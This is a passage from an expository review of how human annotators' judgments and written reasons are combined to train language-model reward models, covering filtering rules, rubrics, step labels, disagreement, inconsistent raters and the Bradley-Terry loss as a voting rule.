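The same project also collected critiques of individual answers. The dataset has 40,821 prompts, with two answers per prompt and up to three critiques per answer, each a paragraph of 50 to 250 words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to turn the critiques into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a complaint that some code lacks explanations becomes "includes inline comments: no". The model had to cite the passage in the critique that supported each criterion. The researchers removed the 2.2% of criteria whose citations didn't match the text and the 13.8% that an answer met only partially.

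Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict matched the language model's extraction 89% of the time. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.45), so even identifying a critique's content involves some judgment.

The researchers then kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one. They measured similarity by converting the criteria into lists of numbers and comparing them, so that "accuracy" could match "correctness". This step removed more than 90% of the criteria, reducing 1.2 million to about 100,000. Merging those that meant the same thing left 33,000.

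This is an intersection rule for written reasons, and it has the same weakness as an intersection mask. If one critique of the rice answer mentions only accuracy and another only tone, the rule discards both criteria. It also favours general criteria that most people think to mention. The most frequent words in the criteria it keeps include "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". A specific observation by one expert is unlikely to match anything in another critique.

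The filter as described checks whether the criteria address the same subject, but not whether the yes-or-no verdicts match. Two annotators could therefore agree that clarity matters and still disagree about whether the answer is clear. Requiring the verdicts to match as well would filter out such cases. It would also avoid the discursive dilemma, because every remaining judgment would belong to each annotator's own consistent set.

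### Rubrics and checklists

With a rubric, people argue about which criteria matter before anyone judges an answer, but annotators can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. For the test set PrincipleBench, Wang, Zeng and colleagues used seven fixed criteria, such as whether an answer contains incorrect information or repeats itself. Three people had judged every criterion, and the researchers kept only unanimous judgments. They also required one answer in each pair to meet the criterion and the other to fail it, which left 487 pairs.

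Keeping only the items that all annotators agree on produces clean labels but discards much of the data. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 52% of the items, and 98% of those shared labels are right. The discarded items are often the difficult ones, so a test without them overstates how well a reward model handles hard cases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built checklists from people's reasons for particular choices. For one dataset, three annotators each compared 350 pairs of creative texts and listed separate, specific reasons. The researchers removed every pair on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. People can reasonably like different things in creative writing, so the 41% removed may include many of the most informative cases.

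They also used a language model to split existing written justifications into checklists. In one example, the task is to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress. According to the expert's checklist, the losing answer omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while the winning one doesn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert but matched none of these points. Its justification cited the winner's emoji and the label describing it as under 100 characters. The larger o3 matched three of the four points.

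### Labels on reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lightman and colleagues that supervising the steps works better than supervising only the final answer in mathematical reasoning. Step labels form a mask with one entry per step, so the voting rules for highlighted words also apply to them.

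Step labels are easier to combine if annotators mark the first error and treat everything after it as unreliable. Suppose three people put the first error in a six-step solution at steps 2, 4 and 5. Only one of them considers steps 2 and 3 unreliable, but two consider step 4 unreliable, and all three consider steps 5 and 6 unreliable. A majority vote at each step therefore places the first error at step 4, the median. With an odd number of annotators, the result always matches at least one annotator's labels on every step, whereas majority voting on highlighted words can produce a selection that no annotator made.

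The median can still be a position that most annotators reject. Here, one annotator thinks the solution failed before step 4 and another thinks step 4 is fine. The annotator who chose step 2 may be stricter, for example by treating a skipped justification as an error, and clearer instructions could resolve that difference. Annotators can also mark the same step for different reasons, just as they can with identical highlights. One may see an arithmetic slip where another sees a method that doesn't apply to the problem. A model trained only on the marked position would learn where the solution failed but not how to repair it.

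### Do reasons make better reward models?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that they didn't. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to compare two answers, write a justification and name the better one, then tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. The "Chat-Hard" part compares good answers with very good ones.

| Training target | RewardBench, overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
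| The choice alone | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Up to three justifications per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| One justification per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Best ordinary reward model trained from scratch on preferences | 92.7 | 83.5 |

Keeping several people's justifications beat keeping one by 2 points overall and by more than 10 on the hard comparisons, though keeping one did slightly better on ordinary chat and on mathematics and code. The researchers suggest that the model benefited from seeing different lines of reasoning that led to the same choice. This is some of the most direct evidence for keeping reasons separate, but three justifications also give the model about three times as much text to train on. Three paraphrases of one person's justification would have been a useful control for this.

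Later experiments, which use reasons as criteria and not as texts to imitate, have had better results. In *RLBFF*, the reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one criterion, and predicts whether the answer meets it. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 78.5 | 68.9 |
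| Shared criteria, with a suitable criterion for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| The same model, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

The second row overstates the benefit of training on reasons. The researchers chose the criterion that best described each part of the test, which gave their model information that the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. When they asked only about accuracy, the advantage fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Choosing the criterion is still useful in practice. A developer could ask this model to score accuracy and tone separately, so that the accurate but curt answer gets a high score for accuracy and a low score for tone.

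The researchers also used a slower version of the reward model, which reasons before it gives a verdict, to train the language model Qwen3-32B. This raised its score on Arena Hard, a test in which another language model compares answers to difficult prompts, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5.

Wang, Liu and colleagues reward a model for both its verdict and its reasons. The model lists reasons, and a second language model matches them one to one with the human checklist, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The reward is

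reward = verdict × average precision

where the verdict is 1 if it matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. Average precision is higher when the list contains more of the human reasons and puts them near the top. For the rice example with both reasons on the checklist, a model that lists only accuracy gets 0.5, and a model that lists accuracy and friendliness first gets 1. With the wrong verdict, either gets 0.

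This raised the average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with rewarding the verdict alone, from 76.8 to 82.9 for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3 to 84.6 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Another language model trained using the larger reward model scored 69.1 on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0 using the verdict-only version.

Training on verdicts alone also made the model's stated reasons worse. The model matched 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%, and 62% of its own reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Training with the combined reward raised the match to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. Some improvement was expected because the model was trained on nearly the same measure of matching, and on the separate creative writing set the match rose only from 24% to 25%.

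The experiment has no equivalent of the random-word control in attention supervision. A model rewarded for matching a language model's reasons, or any specific and checkable reasons, might have improved as much. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it listed.

A third approach lets the model read a reason without training it to reproduce the reason. Dey and colleagues did this with Community Alignment, a dataset that includes annotators' demographic details. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the dataset because standard ways of collecting preferences miss some of them. The paper treats representing diverse preferences as an intermediate step and doesn't recommend that models cater to every preference.

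For each choice in the dataset, Dey and colleagues had a language model write a plausible reason based on the person's background. They trained a model with the reason in its context but left the reason's words out of the loss, because several reasons are equally plausible for any choice and the model might otherwise overfit to an arbitrary one. On measures of how closely models match the personality, values, culture and morality of people in five countries, their method beat the best alternative by a relative 8.6% on average. No annotator gave these reasons, so the result isn't evidence about human disagreement. But the technique would also work with human reasons, and developers wouldn't have to merge them.

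### Several acceptable answers

People can also disagree less than their choices suggest, because a forced choice hides that they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and wrote a short justification every time. They could accept as many answers as they wanted.

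For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had support from two or more of the three judges. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. For a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and praised its balance and realistic options in their justifications.

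The 79% is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the results would have been nearly the same:

| | Observed | Random acceptance at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a majority accepted | 72% | 72% |
| Prompts with two or more such answers | 79% | 80% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers | 21% | 18% |

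The counts therefore provide little evidence that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable. Chua and colleagues tried to rule out indiscriminate acceptance by checking whether people who accepted more answers matched the majority less often. They found no such link (a correlation of −0.09), but random acceptance wouldn't produce one either. The written justifications are better evidence that people had real reasons for accepting several answers, though the researchers present only a few.

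Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt distorts which answers look popular. Answer A won 57 prompts and B won 36, although B had more total acceptances (220 to 212). Tie-breaking may explain much of this, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and the paper's method allows ties to be broken arbitrarily.

The study didn't train a reward model, so it can't show what the lost answers would have changed. Its format is still a practical improvement on forced choice. If someone finds both answers acceptable, forcing them to choose teaches the reward model a difference that may not matter to anyone, and they then have to justify that difference.

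### Reasons that people make up afterwards

One objection is that people may choose first and invent a reason later. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested annotators with a choice-blindness experiment, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Fifty crowdworkers compared pairs of AI answers, and the researchers swapped 200 of their choices. Some people did not report a swap, so an annotator can leave uncorrected a preference opposite to the one they expressed.

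But the experiment also supports collecting explanations. Some participants who didn't report the swap still wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, so a developer could have found the wrongly recorded choice by comparing it with the justification. Asking for reasons may also improve the choices themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it led annotators to evaluate answers more carefully.

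A reason can also be useful for training even if it doesn't accurately describe how someone decided, as long as the person endorses it and would apply it to other answers. If the second annotator in the rice example really values friendliness, knowing this should help predict their choices between other pairs. If it doesn't, the developer has grounds to give the explanation less weight. To check this, the developer needs several comparisons known to come from the same person, which a dataset with anonymous annotators can't provide.

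### Annotators without stable preferences

A more basic objection is that some annotators have no preference to explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

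Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 and an equivalent request in different words a score of 0. The overall inconsistency rate was 36%, but this includes pairs of prompts that differ in harmfulness, which people should score differently. For the pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

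Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of these changes probably came from having fewer annotators, since removing people at random would also flip some close votes. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, which suggests that the effects of inconsistency don't just average out. A ceiling effect may explain part of that gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

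Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who have no real opinion, people who construct one on the spot, and people who misunderstand the task or apply its terms differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three could be consistent, so repeated ratings wouldn't reveal the difference, but written reasons would. In the rice example, the developer learns from the reasons that the two annotators may have been answering different questions.

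Defenders of current practice can reply that richer statistical models, such as ones with separate Bradley-Terry parameters for each annotator, could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such models treat an answer with no opinion behind it as a noisy report of a real opinion. They agree that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They also acknowledge that it is still untested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

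Their findings don't justify dismissing disagreement between people as noise. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite an analysis of two preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, in which people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. They want developers to release each annotator's judgments. When a system must reach one decision, they suggest recording the dissenting reasons alongside the decision, as courts do.

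### Whose view the rule favours

Even when annotators have stable preferences and give honest reasons, the developer has to decide how to weigh people who want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley-Terry loss acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. If developers first take a majority vote on each pair, as many do, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many of these majority votes each answer wins.

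An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows what this does. Three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths:

| How much each type values the summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
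| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Its lead is tiny, at only 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative. A majority vote on each pair turns that into two clear wins. Strong optimisation can also magnify a small lead, since the language model shifts towards whatever scores highest.

Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, which is a fair description if the goal is the highest average value. A developer who cared most about the least satisfied user would deliberately choose the medium summary, since it is the only one that every type values at all, and the numbers don't determine which goal is right.

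The ranking also depends on which answers the developer included. In another of their examples, raising the share of an unpopular third answer among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two leading answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. A language model may produce many near-duplicates of an answer, and their number can affect the scores of unrelated answers.

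Reasons could sometimes remove the need to compromise. If type A users want long summaries to check the details and type B users want short ones to decide what to read, the language model could ask about the user's purpose or put a short summary before a longer one. A reward model trained on anonymous choices cannot discover this. Shirali and colleagues proved that such choices don't even contain enough information to recover the average value. Knowing which two choices came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

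They also studied developers who have feedback from every type of user on every pair and want to train the language model directly, without a reward model. Such a method can avoid bias only by using just the pairs on which all types agree. This gives some support to strict filters like those in HelpSteer, but only if the panel includes every type of user, which a panel of three to five annotators seldom does. Otherwise, the developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type.

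### Which medical methods have carried over

Simple versions of several medical methods already appear in language model feedback. HelpSteer removes outlying scores, which resembles reliability weighting, but it compares each score only with the others for the same pair and doesn't estimate a person's reliability across pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues match reasons one to one, much as MAGI pairs real masks with generated ones. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter gives each person a weight of 0 or 1 depending on how consistent their own judgements are. This is safer than weighting people by their agreement with others, as STAPLE does, because it doesn't penalise someone who consistently holds a minority view.

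None of these projects estimates each annotator's sensitivity and specificity for reasons. A developer could do this after converting critiques into yes-or-no criteria, which have the same form as a mask. It would help with people who write short critiques, because when they don't mention tone, that is little evidence of what they thought of it.

However, there would be little data on each annotator, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* has roughly 19 to 32 retained pairs per annotator on average. Even if a consideration applied to every pair, an estimated sensitivity of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.1. The method would also need a safeguard against STAPLE's assumption of a single truth, which would otherwise reduce the influence of an annotator who always cited tone.

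*RLBFF* tested three levels of similarity for matching criteria, and the middle one worked best, but all three required every annotator to raise the criterion. A simpler comparison, also missing, would train the same reward model on criteria that two of three annotators raised, on criteria that any annotator raised, and on each annotator's criteria separately. This would show whether the 90% of reasons that the filter removed were mostly noise.
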